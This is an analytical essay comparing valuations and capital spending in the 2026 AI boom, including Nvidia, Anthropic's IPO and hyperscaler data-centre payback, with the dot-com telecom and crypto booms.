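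Technology shares on their own look less extreme. According to The Next Web, the sector traded at about 30 times forecast profits in the first half of 2026, compared with 50 at the 2000 peak. For the Nasdaq-100, published forward ratios for March 2000 range from about 60 to more than 80, probably because data companies treat loss-makers differently. The index's forward ratio was about 28 in late October 2025. Over the next year the wider Nasdaq Composite rose about 15% to its peak, while Nasdaq-100 profits were growing at 19% a year in early 2026. The Nasdaq-100's ratio was therefore probably still in the high twenties at the October 2026 peak. The index then fell 13% by 18 November (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*), which would have reduced the ratio to about 24 if forecasts had not changed.

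The US central bank's benchmark interest rate was 6% in late March 2000, compared with 3.50% to 3.75% in the first half of 2026. Investors should discount future profits more heavily when safe investments pay more, so the higher rate makes the prices of 2000 look even harder to justify.

The most common comparison is between Cisco and Nvidia, since each sold the equipment for its boom. *Is the AI boom a bubble waiting to pop?* (Ren and Reinicke, 2026) noted that Cisco traded at over 200 times its previous twelve months' profits in 2000, while Nvidia traded at below 50 times in January 2026. The table below uses figures from each company's last full financial year, which ended about eight months before its peak. For 20 November, it applies the 47.5% fall in Nvidia's shares since 6 October reported in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026).

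| | Cisco, late March 2000 | Nvidia, 6 October 2026 | Nvidia, 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market value | About $555 billion | Nearly $6 trillion | About $3.15 trillion |
| Revenue, last full year | $12.2 billion | $216 billion | $216 billion |
| Profit, last full year | $2.1 billion | $120 billion | $120 billion |
| Price-to-sales ratio | 46 | 28 | 15 |
| Profit margin | 17% | 56% | 56% |
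| Price-earnings ratio | About 265 | About 50 | About 26 |
| Profit growth needed for 10% a year, if the ratio is 20 in ten years | 42% a year | 21% a year | 13% a year |

Cisco's profits nearly tripled between its 1999 and 2009 financial years, growing about 11% a year. That was good growth, but well below the 42% a year needed to justify its share price.

Nvidia was much cheaper than Cisco relative to profit, but the gap relative to sales was much smaller. Most of the difference comes from Nvidia's margin, which is unusually high for a hardware company. If competition or weaker demand had cut that margin to Cisco's 17% without changing revenue, Nvidia's October price would have been about 160 times profit. A low price-earnings ratio is reassuring only if the profits last, and Nvidia's depend on how much its customers keep spending on data centres.

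Nvidia's revenue had also grown since that financial year ended, reaching an annual rate of about $326 billion in the quarter to April 2026. Assuming the same profit margin, the shares traded at about 33 times annualised profit at their October peak and 17 times on 20 November. Anyone who thinks this level of spending can last will consider the shares cheap at 17 times profit.

The Next Web also argued that the technology companies driving the market in 2000 were, taken together, destroying capital. That is true of the new internet companies but not of the established giants. Microsoft and Intel, which were among the largest companies on the Nasdaq along with Cisco, each made more than $7 billion in profit in 1999. Nvidia is therefore better compared with Cisco than with Pets.com, and the loss-making companies of 2026 with those of 2000.

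Far more companies were losing money in 2000 than in the AI wave. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida economist who keeps records of US IPOs, found that only about 14% of the technology companies that went public in 1999 and 2000 were profitable. Most of the unprofitable ones were tiny, and the typical company going public had yearly sales of about $12 million. In the AI wave, the big listed suppliers make large profits, and the losses are concentrated in a few very valuable companies. OpenAI had never made a profit when investors valued it at $852 billion in 2026. Anthropic had made an operating profit in only one of its last seven quarters before its IPO, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). The comparison doesn't work well for the crypto boom because most tokens had no company behind them that could make a profit or a loss.

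### Valuing websites by their visitors

Internet companies often had no profits in 1999, so investors looked at their traffic instead. Yahoo, which ran the most popular collection of websites, was worth about $125 billion in early January 2000, or about $1,000 for each of its roughly 120 million users. Yahoo was one of the profitable internet companies, but its 1999 revenue was less than $5 per user, so it was trading at more than 200 times sales.

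Brett Trueman, Franco Wong and Xiao-Jun Zhang tested whether prices followed traffic in *The Eyeballs Have It* (2000). They used regressions on about 60 internet companies to see which numbers went with higher market values. Higher gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of what a company sells, went with higher market value, but higher net income did not. Numbers of visitors and page views explained part of the variation in market value that the accounting figures did not.

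This pattern has a sensible explanation. A young company that spends heavily on advertising reports a loss, although the advertising may bring in customers for years. Net income deducts all of that spending immediately, while gross profit leaves it out. Traffic may indicate future sales. But the study could show only what investors were paying for, and they may have been paying far too much. In *A Rude Awakening* (2001), Elizabeth Demers and Baruch Lev compared prices before and after the crash in spring 2000 and found that traffic still mattered afterwards, but investors had stopped treating advertising as an investment.

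In *The Valuation and Market Rationality of Internet Stock Prices* (2002), Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson of New York University generously assumed that each internet company could immediately earn the normal profit margin of an established company in its line of business. They multiplied the company's actual revenue by that margin, then divided its market value by the resulting profit. For example, if ordinary booksellers earn 3%, an online bookseller with $100 million of revenue would have a hypothetical profit of $3 million.

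Even with this help, the internet companies as a group were trading at several hundred times earnings. Under the same assumptions as before, a ratio of 600 requires profits to grow 55% a year for ten years. Ofek and Richardson concluded that hardly any companies had ever grown as fast as these prices required, and that the average internet company would have to do so, not just the best one. The assumed profit margin may be too low, since an online business might eventually earn a far higher margin than the shops it replaces, as Google later did in advertising. But even a margin three times as high would only reduce a ratio of 600 to 200.

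### Valuing tokens

Some crypto investors valued tokens by the size of their networks. They used Metcalfe's law, under which a network's value grows roughly with the square of its number of users. The law is based on the number of pairs that users can form, which rises from 45 with ten users to 190 with twenty. Spencer Wheatley, Didier Sornette and colleagues applied a version of it to Bitcoin in *Are Bitcoin Bubbles Predictable?* (2019). Their best fit was a power of about 1.7 instead of 2, and they found at least four occasions when Bitcoin had risen far above the value the rule gave and then crashed.

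The rule has several problems. Most pairs of users never deal with each other. Bob Briscoe, Andrew Odlyzko and Benjamin Tilly argued in *Metcalfe's Law Is Wrong* (2006) that doubling the number of users only slightly more than doubles a network's value, rather than quadrupling it as under Metcalfe's rule. Crypto analysts also count active addresses rather than people, and one person can open a thousand addresses. The worst problem is that rising prices attract users, so the rule can appear to confirm whatever price the market has reached.

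To value tokens connected to lending programs on networks such as Ethereum, investors compared the market value of a program's own token with its "total value locked", the dollar value of the tokens that users had deposited in the program, much as they might compare a bank's value with its assets. A low ratio supposedly meant that the token was cheap.

But the deposits were themselves crypto tokens. If a program holds one million ether and the price of ether goes from $2,000 to $4,000, its total value locked goes from $2 billion to $4 billion without any new deposits. The program's token then looks cheaper relative to its deposits, more people buy it, and its price goes up too. Some money was also counted twice, because many programs gave depositors a receipt token that they could deposit in a second program. Luo and colleagues estimated in *Piercing the Veil of TVL* (2024) that this double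 counting had roughly doubled the total at its peak in December 2021.

Lin William Cong, Ye Li and Neng Wang offered a proper economic theory in *Tokenomics* (2021). In their model, people need a platform's token in order to do business on it, as visitors to a fair might need tickets for the rides. Holding tokens ties up money that could earn a return *r* elsewhere, but the holder gains if the token's price rises, at an expected rate *μ*. The real cost of holding tokens is therefore *r* − *μ*. When the users' demand for tokens equals the number in existence, the price is

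token price = (user activity ÷ number of tokens) × ((1 − *α*) ÷ (*r* − *μ*))^(1/*α*)

User activity combines the number of users, their need to trade and how well the platform works. *α*, a number between zero and one, measures how much of a user's benefit comes from the platform itself rather than from the amount of tokens held.

The formula shows that a token can have a reasonable price even if it never pays its holders anything, and that this price depends heavily on how fast people expect it to rise. Suppose *α* is one half and the return elsewhere is 8%. If people go from expecting no price rise to expecting 4% a year, the cost of holding tokens halves and the price quadruples, even though nobody uses the platform more than before. In the full model, the lower holding cost also attracts more users, and each new user makes the platform more useful to the others.

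Cong, Li and Wang's model explains the value of a token that people have to hold in order to use something. Many tokens in the crypto boom didn't have to be held. If a user can buy a token and spend it within a minute, there is hardly any demand to hold it and its price should be low. Users could also hold stablecoins instead for most purposes. The model therefore describes the best case for a useful token, but much of the money in 2021 went into tokens with very little use except resale.

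### Anthropic's IPO

AI developers have paying customers, so investors can at least compare the companies' valuations with their revenue. They usually use annualised revenue, or the run rate, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* divided a run rate of $65 billion by twelve to show that Anthropic was taking in about $5.4 billion a month.

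Anthropic's IPO in November 2026 was the first chance to check such figures against full published accounts for a developer of leading AI models. The shares were priced at $83, above the $70 to $78 that the company had first proposed. The public bought 1.127 billion shares for $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who were selling (Anthropic, 2026). Seven technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price. According to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026), only SpaceX had gone public at a higher value, $1.77 trillion that June.

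Dina reported that Anthropic was worth about $1.49 trillion "fully diluted" at $83 a share. This counts every share that could exist, including those that employees and lenders have a right to receive. Before the final price was set, Singh's *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* found that the prospectus could yield either value in its title, presumably depending on which shares were included. The fully diluted value implies about 18 billion shares, of which the public bought only about 6%.

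The multiple depends heavily on which revenue figure is used. The accounts in the table come from the amended securities filing of 2 November, as Sacra's *Anthropic* summarised it. The last row uses Sacra's own estimate.

| Revenue figure | Amount | $1.49 trillion as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar year 2025 | $4.6 billion | 325 |
| Twelve months to September 2026 | $35.3 billion | 42 |
| July to September 2026, multiplied by four | $67.8 billion | 22 |
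| October 2026, multiplied by twelve | $80 billion | 19 |

According to Ritter's figures, the typical technology company that went public in 1999 or 2000 sold its shares at about 27 to 32 times its past year's sales. Anthropic, at 42 times, was more expensive by this measure, but it was also far larger and had grown much faster. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was thirteen times that of a year earlier, and any company growing that fast will look expensive relative to its past year's sales.

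A run rate deals with that problem but assumes that the latest month will repeat. During the crypto boom, Coinbase was worth about $86 billion when it began trading in April 2021, or 67 times its 2020 revenue. But it had just estimated its first-quarter revenue at $1.8 billion, a run rate of $7.2 billion a year, which put the multiple at only 12. Revenue for 2021 was close to that, at $7.8 billion, but in 2022 it fell to $3.2 billion and Coinbase lost $2.6 billion.

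Anthropic's growth had slowed before the IPO. Revenue rose 144% between the first and second quarters of 2026 and 47% between the second and third, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Lower prices and contractual discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported that nearly half of all revenue came through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Companies can record these sales differently, which complicates comparisons with rivals. If a customer pays $100 through a marketplace that keeps $20, one company may record $100 of revenue and another $80. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* pointed out that Anthropic recorded the full payment, which made it look larger beside companies that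 subtracted the marketplace's share.

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University known for publishing his valuations of companies, argued that investors would price AI developers at their IPOs instead of valuing them. Valuing a company means estimating its future cash payments, while pricing it means finding out what others are paying per dollar of revenue and paying something similar. He recalled this argument in *The Anthropic IPO Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026), where he also called annualised run rates a "buzzy" metric. Anthropic's history fits his description. In May 2026 private investors priced the company at $965 billion, about 21 times its run rate of $47 billion. The multiple was similar at the IPO, at 19, even though the company's price had risen by more than half in six months.

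In August, when investors expected Anthropic to go public at a valuation of $2 trillion, *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) calculated that this would be 43 times the company's last disclosed revenue.

In its filing, Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, about three times its revenue. Sacra found that $94.3 billion of that was a change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a lender puts in $1 billion and can exchange the note for 50 million shares. If the share price rises from $20 to $80, the lender's claim is worth $4 billion, and the company has to record a $3 billion loss even though it has paid out no money. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likewise attributed the first-half loss to the rise in Anthropic's own value.

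The notes still cost the other shareholders part of their ownership, which goes to the lenders as shares. But the fully diluted value of $1.49 trillion already includes shares of that kind, so an investor who also subtracted the $94.3 billion would count the same cost twice.

Anthropic's ordinary business came close to breaking even, with an operating loss of $1.26 billion, excluding the notes, on revenue of $33.2 billion. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, but that figure doesn't subtract spending on long-lived equipment, so it isn't the amount left over for shareholders.

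Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company attributed this mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, at a much higher price than under long contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Anthropic also published an "adjusted" margin of 15%, down from 19% the quarter before, which excludes the donation-matching charges and employees' pay in shares. Excluding share-based pay makes the company look more profitable than it is, because its staff would presumably want more cash without it.

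The required-growth calculation shows roughly what a buyer at $83 was counting on. For that buyer to earn 10% a year without dividends, Anthropic would have to be worth about $3.9 trillion in ten years. At 20 times earnings, it would need a yearly profit of about $193 billion. If it kept a quarter of its revenue as profit, its revenue would have to reach about $770 billion, somewhat more than Amazon's in 2025. Revenue would have to grow about 25% a year for ten years from October's run rate to reach that level, or 32% a year if the profit margin were 15%. If Anthropic issued new shares, the required growth would be higher still, because the profit would be split among more owners.

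Few companies of any size have grown 25% a year for a decade, though that rate is far below Anthropic's recent growth of 47% in three months. Some of Anthropic's costs are also fixed in advance, because it has signed commitments of about $895 billion, mostly for computing power, that run until 2045. MarketWatch reported that Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook estimated the company was worth $1.42 trillion, but only $1.27 trillion if it spent more than $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 and revenue didn't keep up.

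Buyers also got less control than usual. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and is held by a company the founders own. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated mission, so a valuation based on the largest possible profit for shareholders relies on something the company has not promised.

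### Can uncertainty justify a high price?

All these calculations use a single growth rate, though nobody knows what growth will be. Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, finance professors at the University of Chicago, argued in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2006) that this uncertainty makes a share worth more. They concluded that the Nasdaq was not necessarily in a bubble.

The share in the earlier example, which will pay $5 next year, is worth $100 if the discount rate is 8% and growth is certain to be 3%. If growth is instead equally likely to be 0% or 6%, the average is still 3%, but the share is worth $62.50 in the first case and $250 in the second, an average of $156.25. The good outcome adds more value than the bad one removes, because growth compounds and a shareholder can't lose more than the purchase price.

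If growth is equally likely to be *s* above or *s* below its average *g*, the uncertainty multiplies the share's value by

1 ÷ (1 − *s*² ÷ (*r* − *g*)²)

In the example, *s* is 3% and *r* − *g* is 5%, so the share is worth 1.56 times as much as it would be if growth were certain. With a discount rate of 12%, the multiple would be only 1.125. One of Pástor and Veronesi's main conclusions is that uncertainty about growth raises a share's value most when investors accept low returns.

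This simple version has an absurd consequence. If *s* comes close to *r* − *g*, the share's value goes to infinity. Pástor and Veronesi avoid this by letting a company's unusual profitability last only for a limited time, until competitors catch up. Suppose it lasts *T* years and that possible growth rates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (typical distance from the average) of *s*. The company's expected size at the end is then larger by a factor of

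*e*^(*s*²*T*² ÷ 2)

where *e* is about 2.718. With a standard deviation of 3 percentage points over 20 years, uncertainty adds about 20%. With 6 percentage points it adds about 105%, so doubling the uncertainty has far more than double the effect.

Pástor and Veronesi then calculated how much uncertainty would explain the Nasdaq's price in March 2000, and judged the amount "high but plausible". Their theory also explains how prices can crash without a bubble. In the two-outcome example, if investors learn that growth will be 0%, the share drops 60%, from $156.25 to $62.50, even though the earlier price was reasonable. Nasdaq companies' profits did fall sharply in 2000 and 2001, which gave investors good reason to lower their expectations.

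The argument applies well to AI companies. If Anthropic's revenue grew either 15% or 35% a year for ten years from its October run rate, instead of the steady 25% that the IPO price roughly required, it would reach about $320 billion or $1.6 trillion. The average of the two is about $970 billion, 30% more than steady growth would give. At the same margin and final price-earnings ratio as before, the buyer would earn about 18% a year if revenue grew 35% annually. At 15% growth, revenue would still quadruple, but the buyer would get back hardly more than the purchase price after ten years.

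One objection is that the theory is very hard to prove wrong. Pástor and Veronesi started from the market price and asked how much uncertainty would justify it, but enough uncertainty could justify almost any price. As an independent check, they looked at volatility. Great uncertainty about growth should make prices volatile, since each piece of news changes the forecast a lot, and Nasdaq shares were extremely volatile. But a crowd of speculators would have the same effect, so the volatility is consistent with both explanations.

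A second problem is the discount rate. Investors who own hundreds of companies can mostly ignore uncertainty about any one of them, because good and bad surprises largely cancel out. They can't diversify away uncertainty about a technology that the whole economy relies on, so they should demand a higher return for bearing it, which lowers the price. Pástor and Veronesi addressed this themselves in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009). In their model, a new technology starts small and its risks are easy to diversify. If it succeeds, the economy adopts it, its risks spread across the economy, and discount rates rise. Prices rise and then fall in a pattern that looks like a bubble afterwards but that nobody could have forecast. AI's risks may already have spread this widely by the start of 2026, when Ren and Reinicke found that six companies closely tied to AI made up almost 30%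 of the S&P 500.

The evidence is mixed on whether the falls can be predicted. Greenwood and colleagues found that average returns after prices doubled were no worse than the market's, as Pástor and Veronesi would expect. But the warning signs in the same study should already have been reflected in prices if investors had been weighing the good and bad outcomes correctly.

The most important objection for AI is that the companies may not all be able to succeed at once. Investors in Anthropic, OpenAI or Google can each reasonably hope that their company will reach $1.6 trillion of revenue, about twice what the largest companies in the world take in today. But if the companies are competing for the same customers, some of the revenue one gains will be revenue the others lose, and the sector's total revenue is less uncertain than each company's revenue. Uncertainty can then justify a high price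 for any one of them, but not for all of them at once.

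## Was there enough revenue to pay for what was built?

A cable, a mining machine or an AI chip has to earn back its cost before it becomes obsolete. Telecoms companies in the dot-com boom built far more network than their customers would pay for. Bitcoin miners earned a lot while prices were high, but nearly all of it came from selling new coins rather than from users' fees. AI revenue grew very fast in 2026, but by December it was still well short of what the spending on data centres required.

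### Fibre and the traffic that was supposed to fill it

In the five years after Congress opened US telecoms markets to more competition in 1996, telecoms companies invested more than $500 billion, much of it in fibre-optic cable, switching equipment and mobile networks. Some of the new carriers spent several times their revenue. Level 3, which was building a long-distance fibre network, had revenue of about $1.2 billion in 2000 and capital expenditure of more than $5 billion. Spending at this rate made sense only if traffic was about to grow enormously, as many people believed it was.

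In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, who worked at AT&T's research laboratory during the boom, later looked into the source of the figure. According to Odlyzko (2010), in *off-topic*, the department relied on a white paper from the software company Inktomi, which attributed the figure to Mike O'Dell of UUNET, WorldCom's internet business. But Odlyzko explained in a later message that O'Dell and his colleague John Sidgmore had mostly been talking about the capacity of UUNET's own network. A company can double its capacity by buying equipment, whether or not anyone uses it.

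Simple arithmetic would have exposed the mistake. Doubling every three months, the other common version of the claim, multiplies traffic by 16 in a year and by almost 17 million in six years. The main US internet network carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth* that if traffic had grown that fast, each of 500 million users would have been using about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night, by the end of 2000. Most had modems that could carry at most 28,000 bits per second, and were online for less than an hour a day.

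Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman found that traffic had in fact been doubling about once a year, apart from a short burst of faster growth in 1995 and 1996. Annual doubling is still fast, but it multiplies traffic by 16 over four years, while doubling every 100 days multiplies it by about 25,000.

The best data came from a link between the United States and SWITCH, the Swiss academic network. Its traffic grew 88% a year between May 1996 and February 2001, while its capacity grew 165% a year. At those rates, the share of the link in use would have fallen by about four-fifths over the period. Odlyzko didn't think all the unused capacity was waste. People pay for a fast connection so that pages load quickly, not to keep the line full, just as they buy a powerful computer and leave it idle most of the day.

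National networks had far more spare capacity than that could explain. US companies laid more than 80 million miles of fibre, and 85% to 95% of the fibre laid in the 1990s was still unused four years after the crash, according to *Everyone's wondering if, and when, the AI bubble will pop* (Smith, 2025). Equipment makers had also learned to send many colours of light down a single strand, so each strand in use could carry much more data. Revenue at Ciena, which sold such equipment, fell from $1.6 billion to $300 million.

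The share of unused fibre overstates how much money was wasted, because most of the cost is digging the trench and extra strands are cheap. Odlyzko estimated that companies had spent $150 billion on unnecessary networks in the United States and another $50 billion elsewhere, according to *The Economist*, as quoted in TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003). The American figure is about 30% of the $500 billion, though the two totals may not cover quite the same spending.

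### Crypto fees and mining machines

Bitcoin's equivalent of the fibre network is its mining machines. These computers compete to add the next batch of transactions to the ledger, and the winning machine's owner receives newly created bitcoins plus the fees that users paid. In 2021 miners received about $1 billion in fees and about 330,000 new coins, which were worth more than $15 billion at that year's average price. New coins have value only while people want to buy them, so miners depended on investors for about 94% of their income.

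Ethereum's users paid far more, about $10 billion in fees in 2021. Much of that came from people trading tokens, borrowing against them or buying digital collectibles, and fees fell by more than half in 2022 along with prices. Coinbase also depended on trading, earning about 87% of its 2021 revenue from transactions.

In *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market* (2021), Igor Makarov and Antoinette Schoar examined how people used Bitcoin. They excluded the roughly 90% of ledger volume that had no economic meaning, such as transfers between a person's own addresses. About three-quarters of the rest involved exchanges and similar businesses. This leaves little room for ordinary payments, although the exchanges' customers were not necessarily all speculating, since someone sending money abroad might also use an exchange.

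Miners nevertheless bought machines as if the high prices would last. In December 2021 the US miner Marathon Digital ordered 78,000 of them for about $879 million, more than five times its revenue that year. The Bitcoin software makes mining harder as more machines join, which keeps the supply of new coins almost constant. A new machine therefore earns its owner bitcoins that would otherwise have gone to other miners, without increasing the industry's total output. By the end of 2022 the price of mining machines per unit of computing power had fallen by more than 80% since late 2021.

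### What AI companies spent and earned

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent about $250 billion on capital expenditure in 2024 and about $410 billion in 2025. They expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to Charles Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). In the third quarter, they spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald thought $1 trillion was likely in 2027. Totals depend on what is counted. A FactSet estimate for 2026, reported in EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026), was nearly $800 billion and included finance leases and customers' prepayments.

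Not all of this is for AI. Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter. Of that, $51.1 billion went to its cloud unit, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and much of the rest presumably went to warehouses and deliveries. Cloud companies also run many ordinary websites and databases.

Unlike Level 3, the four companies had large, profitable businesses to draw on. Their combined free cash flow, the cash from operations left after capital expenditure, was still $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Profits from older businesses such as search advertising can cover losses on the new equipment for a while without making that equipment profitable.

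The cloud units were growing quickly. In the last quarter of 2025, AWS took in $35.6 billion and Google Cloud $17.7 billion, a combined annual rate of more than $210 billion, and Microsoft's Azure revenue grew 39%. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reported that growth at both companies was strong again in October 2026. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, predicted that AWS would grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

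Adding cloud revenue to the AI developers' revenue overstates how much customers are paying. If a customer pays OpenAI $100 and OpenAI passes $60 of it to Microsoft for computing, the two companies report $160 of revenue, but the customer has paid only $100. If OpenAI spends another $60 of its investors' money on Microsoft's computing, the total rises to $220. Money from outside customers is therefore a better measure of whether AI is paying for itself.

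On that measure, the two largest independent developers were taking in about $130 billion a year in autumn 2026, with about $80 billion at Anthropic, based on Sacra's October estimate, and $50 billion at OpenAI. In 2025 the technology writer Ed Zitron estimated that five big technology companies would have spent about $560 billion on AI infrastructure in two years and earned only $35 billion from AI. Zitron's comparison, which Smith quotes, looked bad partly because AI's contribution to existing products, such as better-targeted advertising, isn't counted as AI revenue. The developers' revenue has still grown impressively since then.

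OpenAI's revenue grew 50% between the second and third quarters, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), but growth seemed to have stalled by December. A *Wall Street Journal* report, summarised in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026), put annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below internal expectations. That implies a target of about $62 billion.

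The *Journal* relied on anonymous sources, and annualised revenue is an imprecise measure. According to Landymore, OpenAI calculates it by combining income from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its other services. OpenAI responded that its advertising business was growing fast and its revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter.

A $12 billion shortfall is small beside $740 billion of capital expenditure, but OpenAI had made commitments that depended on rapid growth. It had agreed to buy about $750 billion of computing power by the end of the decade, according to *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026). Spread evenly over four years, that is almost $190 billion a year, nearly four times its revenue. OpenAI had about $130 billion in cash and expected to use up $45 billion in 2026. At that rate the cash would last almost three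 years, but it would run out sooner if the computing bill rose as planned.

### The payback calculation

How much revenue would be enough? If equipment costs *C*, lasts *n* years and has to earn a yearly return *r*, and brings in the same amount of cash each year, the amount needed is

yearly cash = *C* × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*))

This is the formula a bank uses to calculate mortgage payments. For $740 billion of equipment that lasts five years and has to earn 10%, it gives about $195 billion a year. If a company keeps half of its revenue as cash after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs, it needs about $390 billion of revenue a year. If the equipment lasts fifteen years, the company needs about half as much revenue each year.

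Neither lifetime is right for everything in a data centre. Alphabet put about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure into servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and 35% into data centres, which it expects to last between seven and forty years. Slok (2026) uses twenty years for a data centre. Applying Alphabet's split to all four companies gives $481 billion for servers, spread over six years, and $259 billion for buildings, spread over twenty.

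A 10% return is a common assumption, and analysts at J.P. Morgan used it in November 2025 to estimate that the AI industry would need about $650 billion of revenue a year. Lenders accept less. The bonds for Hyperion, a data centre that Meta is developing in Louisiana, yielded 6.58%, according to *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A company that earned only that much would repay its lenders but have nothing left for shareholders.

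A cash margin of 50% also looks reasonable for a cloud company. AWS's operating profit was 37% of revenue in 2024, or around 50% after adding back depreciation, a non-cash expense.

| Assumptions for $740 billion of spending | Cash needed each year | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| Everything lasts 5 years, 10% return | $195 billion | $390 billion |
| Everything lasts 15 years, 10% return | $97 billion | $195 billion |
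| Servers last 6 years and buildings 20, 10% return | $141 billion | $282 billion |
| Servers last 3 years and buildings 20, 10% return | $224 billion | $448 billion |
| Servers last 6 years and buildings 20, 6.58% return | $123 billion | $247 billion |

The revenue needed depends much more on the servers' lifetime than on the return. Halving the lifetime raises the revenue needed by $166 billion, while accepting the lower return reduces it by only $35 billion.

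These are revenues for the owner of the data centre. When the owner rents the equipment to an AI developer, the developer's customers have to cover the developer's other costs too. David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, allowed for this in *AI's $600B Question* (2024) by assuming that companies selling AI services need a gross margin of 50% and spend the other half of their revenue on computing. On that assumption, if developers rented all of the equipment, final customers would have to spend $564 billion for the cloud companies to receive $282 billion. Developers rent only some of it, because Meta and Alphabet use a great deal themselves.

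The $130 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic take in is less than a quarter of $564 billion. Revenue from other AI products narrows the gap, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much. If the two developers' combined revenue doubled every year, it would reach $564 billion in a little over two years, but by then the hyperscalers would have two more years of equipment to pay for.

The most worrying part of the calculation is that the table covers only one year of spending, and each new year adds another set of servers and buildings with its own payments. If the four companies spent $740 billion every year for six years, the cloud revenue they needed would climb to about $1.7 trillion a year, and it would keep rising as they added more buildings. The consultancy Bain estimated in 2025 that AI would need $2 trillion of yearly revenue by 2030, assuming capital expenditure of about $500 billion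 a year. The four hyperscalers spent more than that in the first nine months of 2026.

Forecasts of total spending vary widely. In *The cost of compute* (2025), the consultancy McKinsey projected that companies would spend $5.2 trillion on AI data centres by 2030, with scenarios ranging from $3.7 trillion to $7.9 trillion. The larger sums aren't inevitable, because a company that sees demand weakening can cancel next year's servers, but it will find it much harder to recover the money it spent on servers already installed.

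### How long do AI chips stay useful?

A chip can keep working long after it stops being worth running. Nvidia releases a new generation roughly every year, and each does more work for the same electricity. When electricity and space are scarce, an owner may do better to replace a working chip with a newer one.

This dispute became public through accounting. A company that buys $481 billion of servers deducts the cost from profit over their expected life, so a six-year life means about $80 billion of depreciation a year and a three-year life means about $160 billion. Microsoft and Alphabet lengthened their servers' assumed lives from four years to six in 2022 and 2023, which raised their reported profits without changing their cash. In 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five because AI technology was developing quickly.

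Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against US mortgages before 2008, argued in November 2025 that AI chips stay useful for only two or three years. He estimated that the large technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Colliander (2026), in *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*, reported that the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) raised a related concern that these companies' debts run longer than the economic life of many of the chips they finance.

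Nvidia and CoreWeave replied that old chips were still earning money. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in November 2025 that chips shipped six years earlier were still running at full capacity. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told CNBC that after a customer's contract for H100 chips ended, the company rented out the chips, which date from 2022, at 95% of the original price. Companies can train their newest models on the newest chips and use older chips for easier work, such as answering customers' questions.

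This is good evidence against a two-year life but weaker evidence for a six-year one, because both examples come from a shortage, when customers will take any chip they can get. Kress and Intrator also had a large stake in the answer. The telecoms companies had the same problem with long lives. Owners of undersea cables sold capacity on 25-year contracts, but Odlyzko pointed out that, with traffic doubling every year, such a contract was useful for about three years.

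The payback calculation may be too optimistic even with a six-year life, because it assumes that a server earns as much in its last year as in its first. If cash earnings instead fall 20% a year as better chips arrive, the 2026 servers have to earn $169 billion in their first year, rather than $110 billion, to produce the same 10% return.

### Is demand larger than supply?

The hyperscalers' main defence is that they can rent out everything they build. In 2001 most of the fibre was unused, while in 2026 customers were still waiting for chips. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion in October because other companies were late delivering data-centre capacity, not because it lacked customers. Anthropic's $5.0 billion bill for short-notice computing in the third quarter is further evidence of a shortage, since it would not have paid a premium if capacity were plentiful.

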